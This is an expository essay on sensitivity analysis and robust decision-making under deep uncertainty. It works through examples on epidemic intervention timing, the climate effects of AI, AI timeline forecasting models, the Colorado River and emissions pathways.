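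Suppose the official must choose between a modest measure that is ready in week 1 and a stronger one that won't be ready until week 4. By week 10, the early measure has lowered the exponent by nine times its strength, and the late measure by six times its strength. If the official cares only about infections in week 10 and the costs are equal, the late measure is better only if it is more than one and a half times as strong. The growth rate r accounts for most of the variance in the outcome but doesn't affect this comparison, so measuring it perfectly would make the forecast much more precise without helping the official choose.

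Whether to act at all, by contrast, can depend on either estimate. Suppose an outbreak starts at 100 infections a week with a weekly growth rate of r = 0.25, and the intervention lowers that rate by k = 0.15. Intervening in week 4 prevents about 720 infections in week 10. Counting only that week, the intervention is worth its $400,000 cost if each infection does $1,000 of damage. The decision reverses if r is below 0.19 or k is below about 0.07, with the other input unchanged. Both break-even values are within one standard deviation of the original estimates, so uncertainty about either input could change the decision. How much the official should spend to reduce that uncertainty depends on the cost of waiting. Finding combinations of inputs that make a policy fail requires searching many model runs.

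### An assessment of AI and climate

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) gives different answers to these questions. It adds an AI industry to DICE, a standard model that links the world economy to the climate, under two economic scenarios. In one, AI has a modest effect on growth, like earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution and annual growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100.

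Under each prospect they varied five inputs. Two are familiar from climate economics, namely how much economic damage warming does and the *discount rate*, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. The other three are how much AI helps people adapt to a warmer climate, how quickly AI's own carbon emissions per unit of capital fall, and how much AI applications cut emissions elsewhere.

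The damage assumption had the largest influence on every outcome examined. Higher damages even reduced warming when climate policy was weak, because they shrank the economy and its emissions. The best carbon price depended mainly on the discount rate and the damage assumption, and uncertainty about AI's emissions and how much AI helps with adaptation didn't fundamentally change it. Someone setting a carbon tax would therefore gain more from settling arguments about damages and discounting than from measuring data centres' electricity use more precisely.

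Better evidence can narrow the range of damages, but the discount rate is partly a judgement about how much people today should care about later generations. Ye and colleagues took one of their four values for it from a survey of philosophers. An index measures how much variance would disappear if the true value of an assumption became known, but a value judgement may not have a true value.

The ranking also leaves out the largest difference in the study, so a reader who saw only the ranking might conclude that assumptions about AI hardly matter for the climate. Under weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 if it resembles earlier information technology and 0.8°C if it resembles an industrial revolution. The best carbon tax in 2100 is $291 a tonne in the first case and $557 in the second. The ranking doesn't include the choice between these two prospects because the five inputs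 vary only within each one. Ye and colleagues call this choice a deeper source of uncertainty for warming and for the balance between investing in AI and cutting emissions.

They also asked what it would take to reverse their finding that AI adds to emissions overall. AI applications would have to cut the carbon emitted per unit of economic activity by about 28 percent under the modest prospect and about 90 percent under the industrial revolution. They consider the 90 percent cut likely to be unrealistic, comparing it to moving the whole world from Pakistan's present carbon intensity to Sweden's by 2050. Break-even values like these are useful because they can be calculated without a probability distribution, and readers can judge for themselves whether they are plausible.

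Climate researchers have used the same approach to decide whether to act immediately. *Scenario and sensitivity analysis of climate targets*, part of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) 2007 assessment, reviews one such study. The study found that keeping warming to roughly 2°C required immediate emissions cuts if doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet by 3°C. Delay would be safe for that target only if the figure were 1°C or lower, which the IPCC considered unlikely. The exact figure strongly affects the predicted temperature, but most of its plausible range leads to the same decision.

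### Models of AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will automate its own development depend heavily on a few inputs, many of them guesses. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when an AI system could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. It starts from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human.

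Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, with a steady doubling time. The AI Futures Project prefers to assume that each doubling will be easier than the last, which makes growth *superexponential*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that switching to a plain exponential, with his other settings unchanged, delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the more recent doubling time of about four months brought the date back to 2030. Changing the trend's assumed shape or current slope therefore moved the date by four or five years. By comparison, three months of new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project.

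In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports a much larger effect, writing that the input controlling whether doublings get easier could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His test and Kokotajlo's may have covered different ranges or used different values for the other inputs, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how much an input matters.

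A sensitivity analysis can miss an influential input if that input is held fixed, as happened with the model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the model's superexponential version, the time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon by then whether it starts from tasks of 15 minutes or 15 millionths of a second, even without AI speeding up research. The forecasters ran many simulations with different values for other inputs but kept the 10 percent fixed, so the spread of their results did not include any uncertainty about it. Published criticism of the model focused on this curve and the thin evidence for it, and a later version varied the 10 percent as well.

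Kwa's alternative has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not use time horizons. Its median forecast for when AI will automate 99 percent of AI research and development is 2032. For each value of an input, Kwa let the others vary and plotted the median year. This is close to what a first-order index measures, and it covers far more combinations than changing one input while holding the rest fixed.

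The date depended mainly on two inputs. One is how quickly software improvements get harder to find. The other is how much more efficient AI has to become to raise the automated share of research from 50 to 73 percent, which Kwa put at between about 4.5 and 67 times. The relative importance of human labour and computing power made little difference, because both grow fast in the model. The date would move past 2036 only if both main inputs were high.

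METR's ranking doesn't show which policies would change the date. Kwa used the same growth paths for computing power and the human research workforce in every simulation, so they add nothing to the spread of simulated dates. Computing power, for example, always grows 2.6-fold each year until 2029. But a cap on computing power or a pause in development would work by changing these paths, and Kwa makes an exception for deliberate slowing when he predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036. An analyst studying a pause would have to vary the paths, and the inputs that determine the best date for a pause may not be the ones that determine when AI arrives.

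*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, links automation to *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for software improvements. One input, T, is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do essentially every task in the economy. (This is different from the horizon T in the model of growing harm.) Another input, the "FLOP gap", is the number of powers of ten of effective compute between the point where automation starts to rise and the point where it is complete. Between those two points, the automated share of tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

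Suppose, as a simplification, that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Making T ten times larger then delays full automation by a year. Widening the gap from four powers of ten to six leaves the date of full automation unchanged but starts the rise in automation two years earlier, making it more gradual. In the full model, the gap also affects the final date, because automation raises economic output, which can pay for more computing power. A government planning for unemployment might therefore rank the importance of T and the gap differently from one planning for AI that outperforms people at everything.

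*Takeoff* models forecast how fast AI improves once it does most of the research, which is where timeline models stop. In the AI Futures Model, that speed depends largely on whether AI gets better at choosing research directions faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of AI's contribution to research can take less time than the last, even without more computing power. With the median settings, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before, but in 38 percent of simulations the doublings speed up. Because the plausible outcomes include both progress that accelerates on its own and progress that needs more computing power to continue, the average speed is a poor summary. It is more useful to know which inputs determine whether the doublings speed up.

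### Mechanisms missing from the model

An index can only measure the effect of mechanisms that the model includes. For example, warming can cause land and oceans to absorb less carbon dioxide, which adds to the warming, but most of the studies the IPCC reviewed in the same assessment left this feedback out. According to a simple model, including it could add up to 1°C by 2100. Varying every input in the studies that left it out would not have revealed this additional warming.

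Similarly, the two models from the AI Futures Project gave different dates mostly because the model itself changed. With median settings and superexponential growth, the *AI 2027* model predicted a "superhuman coder" in January 2027, while the model of December 2025 predicted one in December 2031. New estimates of the inputs account for about one year of the delay, and slower projected growth in computing power and staff for about another. The other three years came mostly from changes to the model's structure and a bug fix. The old version didn't account for software research getting harder as it progresses, or for the computing power that experiments need, and a programming error exaggerated AI's early help with research. The forecasters say they hadn't realised they were making the assumption about research difficulty, so they could not have given it a range of values.

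When analysts know that they disagree about a mechanism, they can turn the disagreement into an input, such as a switch between exponential and superexponential growth, and measure its effect as they would for any other input. They can also build a second model with a different structure. Kwa built a simpler model that gave similar dates to the AI Futures Model, and took this as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions survive simplification. But the two models are closely related. Both leave out the effects of AI on the wider economy that could speed up AI development, so comparing their dates doesn't test whether that omission matters.

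Forecasters can use their judgement to allow for unknown errors. Eli Lifland, who also worked on the AI Futures Model, moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model may contain mistakes and doesn't represent shortages of training data. Making such an adjustment is more honest than presenting the model's spread as if it covered every source of error, though nobody can check in advance whether the adjustment is the right size.

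Comparing a model with past data can reveal that it is missing a mechanism, but Kwa thinks this is probably not feasible for his model because AI automated very little research before 2025. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies challenge the core assumptions of influential models, publish sensitivity analyses, and compare predictions with outcomes as evidence accumulates.

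## Finding the futures in which an intervention fails

Formal decision analysis starts with probabilities, which the parties can't agree on under deep uncertainty. In robust decision-making, the analyst starts with a proposed strategy and looks for futures in which it would fail. The parties don't discuss how likely those futures are until the end, when only a few remain.

1. The parties agree on the levers, uncertainties, relationships and measures to include, and someone proposes a strategy.
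2. A program runs that strategy and its rivals through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. The analyst marks the runs in which the strategy fails, either because it misses a fixed goal or because a rival would have done much better.
4. A statistical search looks for conditions that the failures share, such as fast growth together with a late start.
5. The parties amend the strategy to cope with those conditions and return to step 2.

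They stop when they find no serious failures, or when they run out of time or ideas. They then choose the latest version of the strategy, betting that the futures in which it still fails won't happen.

### Regret

One way to mark failures is by *regret*, the difference between what a strategy achieves in a given future and what the best available strategy would have achieved there. For strategy j in future f,

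Regret(j, f) = (best performance of any strategy in f) − (performance of j in f)

Suppose the example outbreak grows at 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 per week, and nobody knows which. The official can do nothing, pay $1 million for a modest measure that lowers the growth rate by 0.05, or pay $8 million for a strong one that lowers it by 0.15. Either measure would start in week 8. The table shows each strategy's total cost, which is the price of the measure plus $1,000 for each infection in week 20. Because these are costs, a strategy's regret is its cost minus the lowest cost in the same column.

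| Cost in $ millions (regret in brackets) | Slow growth, 0.10 | Medium growth, 0.20 | Fast growth, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.7 (0) | 5.5 (1.5) | 40.3 (25.7) |
| Modest measure | 1.4 (0.7) | 4.0 (0) | 23.1 (8.5) |
| Strong measure | 8.1 (7.4) | 8.9 (4.9) | 14.7 (0) |

Each strategy is best in one future. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the strong measure. Lempert and colleagues use a looser standard, calling a strategy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and on the measures of success that different people care about. They sometimes divide regret by the best attainable result, since a shortfall of $100 matters more to someone who could have earned $200 than to someone who could have earned $1 million.

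If the growth rate became clear by week 8, an official who waited until then to choose a measure would have no regret in any of the three futures. This is why amended strategies are often adaptive, meaning they specify different actions depending on what people observe.

### Describing the failures

The table shows where a strategy fails across three futures, but with thousands of runs and dozens of inputs, analysts use *scenario discovery* to find the failures. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines the resulting scenarios as sets of futures in which a policy misses its goals. Analysts use the pattern of failures to identify which uncertainties separate these scenarios, whereas for "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" those uncertainties were chosen in advance.

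The Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) is one of the most common tools. It treats each input as an axis, so the runs are points inside a box, and then shrinks the box.

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each input, try cutting off a small share of the runs, say 5 percent, at the top of its range and then at the bottom.
3. Make whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box.
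4. Repeat with the smaller box until few runs remain.

The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so a single poor one does little damage.

Suppose a measure fails in 200 of 1,000 runs of a detailed epidemic model. The first cut removes the 50 runs with the slowest growth, only one of which was a failure. That leaves 199 failures in 950 runs, and the proportion rises from 20 to 20.9 percent. After about 33 cuts the box contains 180 runs, and 150 of them are failures. It has two conditions: the outbreak grows faster than 0.27 per week, and the measure starts after week 9. Two numbers show how well this describes the failures:

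coverage = failures in the box / all failures = 150 / 200 = 75 percent

density = failures in the box / all runs in the box = 150 / 180 = 83 percent

The box misses 50 failures and includes 30 successes. Coverage and density are the same as recall and precision in statistics (*REDS*, 2019). More cutting usually raises density but lowers coverage. A box of 90 runs with 86 failures would have a density of 96 percent but a coverage of only 43 percent. PRIM therefore returns the whole sequence of boxes for the analyst to choose from, and the analyst must also consider how many conditions a reader can keep in mind.

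The trade-off can be steep. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, follows the settings of Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert, who developed scenario discovery. Of its 882 runs, 89 are of interest. The first box holds 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100 percent. But its coverage is only 51 percent, and describing it takes conditions on six inputs. Sorting runs with a decision tree often gives better coverage and density than PRIM, but according to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

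PRIM also tends to overfit, adding conditions that reflect chance patterns in the sample. Analysts can check for this by dropping each condition in turn. Suppose that without the condition on the start date, the box would hold 300 runs and 170 failures, or 57 percent. A random 180 of those runs would contain about 102 failures, far fewer than the 150 in the actual box, so the condition is informative. Now suppose a third condition, on the length of hospital stays, had only trimmed the box from 190 runs with 157 failures to 180 runs with 150. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the analyst should remove the condition.

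A second check is to rerun PRIM on random subsets of the model runs and count how often each condition reappears. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) reports results of this check for an energy model. The condition on the backstop price of biomass reappeared in 70 percent of the reruns that matched the original box's coverage and in all of those that matched its density. The condition on the cost of cellulosic fuel is less reliable, since it reappeared in 50 and 80 percent, respectively.

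### A century of growth and pollution

Lempert and colleagues went through the whole cycle in their 2003 study of growth and the environment, though they found failures with computer searches and maps of regret rather than with PRIM. They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which simulates the economy, population and environment of a rich North and a poorer South and has 43 uncertain inputs. Pollution rises if the economy grows faster than what they call the *decoupling rate*, the rate at which pollution per unit of output falls. Once pollution passes a threshold, the environment starts to deteriorate, but nobody in the model knows the threshold until then. When people in the model detect the damage, they choose new policies to suit their own circumstances.

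The study scored each future by the annual improvement in income and life expectancy. It used four measures, which covered either the North alone or the whole world, and either included or left out the state of the environment. On the whole-world measure that leaves out the environment, the actual twentieth century scores 2.1 percent. A regret of one percentage point is roughly the difference between that century and a hundred years like the 1930s and 1940s.

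Lempert and colleagues first tested fixed strategies, which raised the decoupling rate by a set amount and kept it there until damage appeared. They tried all 16 combinations of increases of 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in the North and the South. "Slight Speed-Up", with one point in each region, looked robust on the measure that included only the North's income and life expectancy. On the measure that included the whole world and the environment, it failed badly in futures where growth outpaced decoupling. "Crash Effort", with two points in the North and four in the South, did well in those futures but wasted money where pollution would have fallen anyway. All 16 strategies failed over a wide range of futures on at least one measure, because the right amount of effort depends on the gap between growth and decoupling, which isn't known when a fixed strategy is chosen.

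They next tried *milestones*, which set a result to reach and let the effort vary. "No Increase" required decoupling to keep pace with economic growth after 2010. If decoupling was already fast enough, the policy cost nothing. This looked much better until a computer search from 500 random starting points found futures in which it failed. In the worst one, speeding up decoupling in the South cost about ten times as much as past experience suggested. The policy still required the South to meet the milestone, which wrecked its economy. The policy scored −7 percent, while the best alternative scored 6 percent, a regret of 13 points.

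The third version, "Safety Valve", kept the milestone but relaxed it whenever the annual cost in a region passed 1 percent of GDP. It did about as well as No Increase in most futures, and much better where growth was high and decoupling slow. Another search found that it does badly when cutting pollution is expensive and people's health is very sensitive to the environment, because the cost limit then allows pollution to rise until epidemics devastate the South. Safety Valve scored −10 percent in its worst future, and even the best alternative scored −2 percent.

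The improvement came from making the policy respond first to growth and then to cost. Each amendment addressed a failure that the previous round had revealed. The conditions under which a policy fails can also become indicators to watch. Lempert and colleagues don't offer Safety Valve as advice on the environment. Their coworkers at RAND stood in for the people a real decision would affect, and Wonderland can't represent spending on education, for example.

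### The Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation has used closely related methods to plan the operation of Lake Powell and Lake Mead, reservoirs on the Colorado River. Seven states share the river, and the current rules expire at the end of 2026. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier use of robust decision-making in the basin. In January 2026, the Bureau published a draft environmental impact statement (DEIS) with five alternatives for the new rules. The Bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) identifies future streamflow as the main influence on how each alternative performs. According to the Bureau's *P26 DEIS Appendix E*, scientists do not agree on how to assign probabilities to different flows.

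The Bureau therefore asks how broad a range of flows each alternative can meet its goals under, and which flows are likely to make it miss them. McNeece (2026) reports in *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators* that the draft covers 1,200 possible futures. For the final statement, modellers ran each alternative on 400 streamflow sequences that systematically cover a broad range of conditions (Callihan, 2026, *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses*).

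Fleck (2026), in *In which my colleagues and I share thoughts on the future*, quotes the draft's bleakest finding: "In critically dry periods, all alternatives have unacceptable performance." The obvious next step is to amend an alternative. The water researcher Brad Udall proposed changing one that he thought cut water deliveries too little. According to Sentinel Colorado, he said that raising its maximum cut from 2.1 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) to 3 or 4 million would make it perform much like two of the others. More simulations could test his claim and show how the larger cuts would affect the people who depend on the water.

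### Probabilities, ranges and rankings

Safety Valve had a regret above 2 percent in 51 of 2,278 futures, but this doesn't mean that it has a 2 percent chance of failing. The program spread its samples evenly across the range of each input, and the real world has no reason to do the same. Lempert and colleagues asked instead how likely the failures would have to be before another strategy became the better bet. The strongest rival in those 51 futures was a set of looser milestones, enforced at any cost. If each of the 51 is φ times as likely as each of the other 2,227, their combined probability is

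51φ / (51φ + 2,227)

The rival's expected regret falls below Safety Valve's only when φ reaches nearly 10, which means the failures have a combined probability of just under 19 percent. A decision-maker who thinks the failures are less likely than that should keep Safety Valve, and doesn't need a distribution for each of the 43 inputs. The calculation assumes that all 51 failures are equally likely, and that all the other futures are equally likely. Changing the model can also change the critical value of φ, which fell to about 5 when the researchers added a technological surprise that speeds up decoupling.

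The ranges are also open to dispute. If the planner samples growth rates up to 0.40 per week instead of 0.30, more runs will fail, although nothing about the outbreak has changed. Lempert and colleagues discarded more than half of their 5,000 original samples because the population projections looked implausible. They advise analysts to include doubtful futures at first, because the parties can reject an impossible one later but can't examine one that nobody simulated. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports a complaint that the draft's flow estimates don't allow for future scarcity caused by climate change. Adding drier futures would raise the share of failures, but it would have less effect on a finding such as "this plan fails when flows drop below a certain level" if the original runs included flows on both sides of that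 level.

Which futures count as failures also depends on how failure is defined. In the outbreak table, if failure means a regret above $8 million, the modest measure fails when growth is fast and the strong measure never fails. With a limit of $5 million, each fails once, and with a limit of $9 million, neither does. An analyst can repeat the search with several limits and report only the conditions that keep appearing. If the choice of strategy depends on the limit, the parties have to decide how large a loss they would accept, which is a value judgement.

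Different criteria for robustness can also rank the same strategies differently. The strong measure in the table has the smallest maximum regret, $7.4 million compared with $8.5 million for the modest one. But the modest measure has the lower average regret, $3.1 million compared with $4.1 million, if the three futures count equally, which amounts to giving each a probability of one third. The same happened in the RAND study, where Safety Valve had lower regret than the milestone strategies in most of the 5,000 sampled futures, but No Increase had the smallest maximum regret.

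That maximum is unreliable, because the directed searches had found a regret of 13 points for No Increase and only 8 for Safety Valve. The searches compared the two strategies with slightly different sets of rivals, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, a ranking by maximum regret depends on finding the worst future, and a random sample can easily miss it. Lempert and colleagues also used Sobol indices to examine what drives each strategy's regret. No Increase's regret depended mostly on growth, decoupling and the cost of policy, while Safety Valve's depended mostly on the environment and on the values and abilities of future decision-makers. People who disagree about which strategy is more robust may differ on which of these factors they would rather rely on.

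Regret can also make a terrible future look acceptable. In Safety Valve's worst future, the best alternative has zero regret but still leaves the world worse off every year. The Bureau of Reclamation's fixed goals avoid this problem because every alternative can fail them at once, as happened in the critically dry periods. But when every alternative fails, regret can still show which would do the least damage, unlike a simple count of failures.

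## How an intervention's effect changes with its start date

The measure in the detailed epidemic model failed mostly in futures where the outbreak grew fast and the measure started after week 9. A government can't choose how fast an outbreak grows, but it has some control over when the measure starts. The same measure can prevent far more harm if it starts on one date rather than another.

### The cost of waiting

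In the model of growing harm, an intervention of strength k that starts at time s takes k(T − s) off the exponent by the horizon T. If the start slips by a period d, it takes off kd less, so

level with the delay / level without it = exp(kd)

If a measure lowers the growth rate by k = 0.3 per week, starting it one week later raises infections in the final week by 35 percent, because exp(0.3) is 1.35. Starting it two weeks later raises them by 82 percent. The second week of delay adds more infections than the first because its 35 percent increase applies to a level that the first week has already raised.

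The growth rate r doesn't appear in the ratio, so delaying this measure by a week raises later weekly infections by 35 percent whether the outbreak is slow or fast. Delaying a weak measure (k = 0.05) by a week raises them by only 5 percent. The number of extra infections, however, depends heavily on r. Suppose the outbreak starts at 100 infections a week and the stronger measure begins in week 9 instead of week 8. The delay adds about 140 infections in week 20 if r = 0.25, and about 1,050 if r = 0.35.

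Growth also affects the proportional increase in infections caused by a delay if officials care about the total over the whole epidemic. Suppose the measure turns growth into decline (k is larger than r) and stays in force until the outbreak dies out. Infections then fall along a curve of the same shape whenever the measure starts, but from a level of X0·exp(rs). Waiting for a period d multiplies that whole curve by exp(rd), and the total before the start grows by roughly the same factor. With r = 0.25 and k = 0.3, a week's delay raises the eventual total by about 29 percent.

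Measures rarely take full effect immediately. In the formula, a measure that strengthens evenly over two weeks has the same final effect as one that starts at full strength after one week. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* also reports that, in a model of Germany's outbreak, case numbers were fairly similar whether restrictions took effect suddenly or gradually, as long as the change was centred on the same day. Moving strict restrictions by five days, however, made a major difference in the model.

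### Moving the measures of March 2020

Researchers estimate what an earlier start would have done in a real epidemic by fitting a model to the recorded data, moving the measures to an earlier date and running the model again. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, did this with a model of 3,142 US counties linked by commuting and other travel. They used cases and deaths reported up to 3 May 2020 to estimate how transmission changed from day to day. They then took the sequence of transmission rates that began on 15 March, as distancing measures were spreading across the country, and started it on 8 March or 1 March instead.

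In an early version of the study, starting one week sooner would have avoided about 35,000 deaths by 3 May, or 54 percent of the total (95 percent interval: 44 to 64 percent). In the New York area, where the epidemic was most intense, it would have avoided 86 percent. Starting two weeks sooner would have avoided 89 percent of deaths nationally. *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium review with the same title as the study, summarises a draft that put this last figure at 83 percent. If growth had been constant, a 54 percent reduction from starting one week sooner would imply a 79 percent reduction from starting two weeks sooner. Both drafts report a larger two-week reduction, which would make sense if the epidemic was growing faster in the first week of March than in the second.

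*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* simulated starting both England's social distancing measures and its lockdown earlier. Starting them one week earlier reduced the model's total of laboratory-confirmed cases by 1 June from about 158,000 to 41,000, or by 74 percent. Starting two weeks earlier reduced it by 93 percent, as expected under constant growth. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson estimated that infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that pace they grow 3.2 to 3.7 times in a week, so the formula for totals gives a reduction of 68 to 73 percent for acting a week earlier, close to the model's result.

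The Inquiry's own estimate is lower. According to *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, by its chair, Hallett, imposing the lockdown of 23 March one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The estimate is probably lower because it changes only the lockdown's date. The government had already introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March, including household quarantine and social distancing, and these would have slowed growth in the week before the lockdown. A 48 percent reduction corresponds to infections doubling about every seven days in that week instead of every four.

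The estimate is also less certain than the Inquiry first made it sound. Its executive summary claimed that modelling "has established" the reduction, and the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* took up a complaint about this wording. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive and noted that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. The Inquiry kept its conclusion that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which it based on all the evidence and not just this model.

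### Caution before the orders

The main criticism of these studies is that they do not account for people who start avoiding one another before any government tells them to. The Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium objects that Pei and colleagues treat every change in behaviour as a response to official measures. It adds that people might not have complied as readily a week or two earlier, when the threat seemed smaller.

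Suppose the growth rate falls by 0.3 per week, but people's own caution accounts for 0.2 of that and would have come on the same date anyway. By the delay formula, delaying the order by a week then makes the epidemic larger by exp(0.1) − 1, or about 11 percent. If the order had caused the whole drop, the increase would be about 35 percent.

Behaviour changed early in some places. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility* estimates that without the response that preceded Spain's lockdown, the first wave would have killed about 45,400 people instead of the 27,800 reported. That response may have included official measures as well as private caution, so the difference can't all be attributed to voluntary changes in behaviour.

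Defenders of the timing studies reply that the calculation about behaviour is still valid whatever prompted the change. If Americans had reduced their contacts a week sooner, far fewer would have died by May. The model can't show whether an order on 8 March would have had that effect. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that compliance might have lagged, but point out that South Korea and Italy were already responding aggressively by the end of February. For England, Connah indicates that the estimate of 23,000 deaths did allow for voluntary restrictions in the week before the lockdown, although the academic paper behind it had not made this clear.

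Another way to test the objection is to compare places that acted at different times. *Timing of social distancing policies and COVID-19 mortality* compares US counties and finds that adopting distancing measures one day sooner lowered the death rate by about 1.9 percent. Over a week, that compounds to about 13 percent, a quarter of the reduction in Pei and colleagues' model. Much of the gap may arise because the comparison, unlike the model, doesn't assume that private caution would have started earlier if the orders had. But if counties that expected a bad outbreak acted sooner, the comparison will make early action look less useful than it was, as happened with the safety policy in the 200 possible worlds.

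Some critics think the effect is smaller still. A piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 percent on average, and concludes that a 48 percent reduction from one extra week is not credible. This reasoning fits the formula, since delaying a measure that has little effect makes little difference. However, an average over many lockdowns can hide large differences between those that began while infections were doubling every few days and those that began after people had already changed their behaviour. There is strong evidence that the timing of people's reductions in contact mattered, but how much the timing of government orders mattered is still disputed.

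### Measures that cannot last

So far the intervention has stayed in force. If it can last only for a period L, then under the formula it subtracts kL from the exponent whenever it starts, so the start date doesn't affect the level of infections once the intervention is over. In a real epidemic the date does matter, because the number of people who can still be infected gradually falls, which the formula leaves out.

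The standard SIR model divides the population into people who are susceptible, infectious or recovered, and makes new infections proportional to the susceptible share multiplied by the infectious share. Suppose each infectious person would infect three others if everyone were susceptible. When a third of the population is susceptible, each infects one other on average, and the epidemic stops growing. With no intervention, 30 percent of the population is infectious at the peak and 94 percent eventually catch the disease.

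If a measure stops all transmission until almost nobody is infectious and then ends, the disease can spread again from the few infections that remain.

| Have caught the disease when the measure starts | Infectious at that moment | Infectious at the later peak | Have caught it by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 29% | 94% |
| 10% | 6% | 24% | 92% |
| 24% | 15% | 15% | 89% |
| 50% | 27% | 3% | 79% |
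| 67% | 30% | No second wave | 67% |

In the first row, 99 percent of people are still susceptible when the measure ends, so nearly the same epidemic happens later. In the last row, too few susceptible people remain for a second wave, but hospitals have already had to handle the full first wave. The higher of the two peaks is lowest when the peaks before and after the measure are equal, at about 15 percent.

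*Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) proved that the best time-limited measure always produces two equal peaks in this model. In the paper's main example, infections last 14 days on average and the measure can last 28 days. The best strategy first holds the number of infectious people constant, which reduces the number of susceptible people at a controlled rate, and then stops transmission completely. This lowers the peak from about 30 percent of the population to under 15 percent. A fixed level of restriction for the whole 28 days does almost as well if it starts at the right time.

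Starting a week late barely lowers the peak, especially if the measure is a complete shutdown. Starting a week early also does much worse than starting on time, because a large second wave follows. But the second wave is smaller and slower than the first would have been, since some people caught the disease and recovered during the measure. It also comes later, so the government has time to correct its mistake. After a late start, the highest peak has already happened when the measure begins.

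The best start date is hard to hit because it falls while infections are growing almost exponentially, when a few days make a large difference. Morris and colleagues calculated that date by assuming that officials know exactly how many people are infectious, which is never true in practice. They therefore advise against aiming for it and recommend acting strongly, early and, ideally, for a long time.

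The best start date also depends on the aim. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* (Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller, 2021) simulated a measure that blocks 80% of transmissions for twice the length of a typical infection. Starting at the first sign of the disease delayed infections the most. Starting once the epidemic was established but still growing lowered the peak the most, and starting shortly before the peak minimised total infections. This last result may explain why some cities that acted later in the 1918 influenza pandemic had fewer deaths. In 2009, by contrast, many schools closed after the first case of a new influenza, and almost everyone was still susceptible when they reopened.

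Both studies assume that the government cannot extend or repeat the measure. If it can keep infections low until a vaccine arrives, it has little reason to wait, because many people who would have caught the disease in a second wave never do. Morris and colleagues note that some countries, such as Vietnam, Taiwan and New Zealand, can also eliminate the disease locally. A temporary pause in AI development involves a similar choice of start date, although AI development has no exact equivalent of a shrinking supply of susceptible people.

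### Emissions and long-lived equipment

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, and warming depends roughly on the total emitted so far. If emissions are steady, each year of delay adds one more year's emissions to that total instead of multiplying it.

However, if emissions fall in a straight line to zero, each year of delay takes two years off the time available for the decline. Suppose a temperature limit allows the world to emit 20 more years' worth of carbon dioxide at today's rate. Emissions average half of today's rate during a straight-line decline, so a decline that starts now can take 40 years. After five years of waiting, 15 years' worth is left and the decline can take only 30 years. After ten years of waiting, it can take only 20.

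A country can estimate the effect of delay by modeling the same plan with two start dates. The Marshall Islands did this in its long-term climate strategy, according to WRI's *By Stress-Testing with Different Scenarios, Countries’ Long-Term Climate Strategies Can Plan*. Its two scenarios contain the same policies, but one starts them 15 years later. This isolates the effect of the start date on emissions in 2050. It is less useful for estimating cost, since a country that starts 15 years later will buy different technology at different prices.

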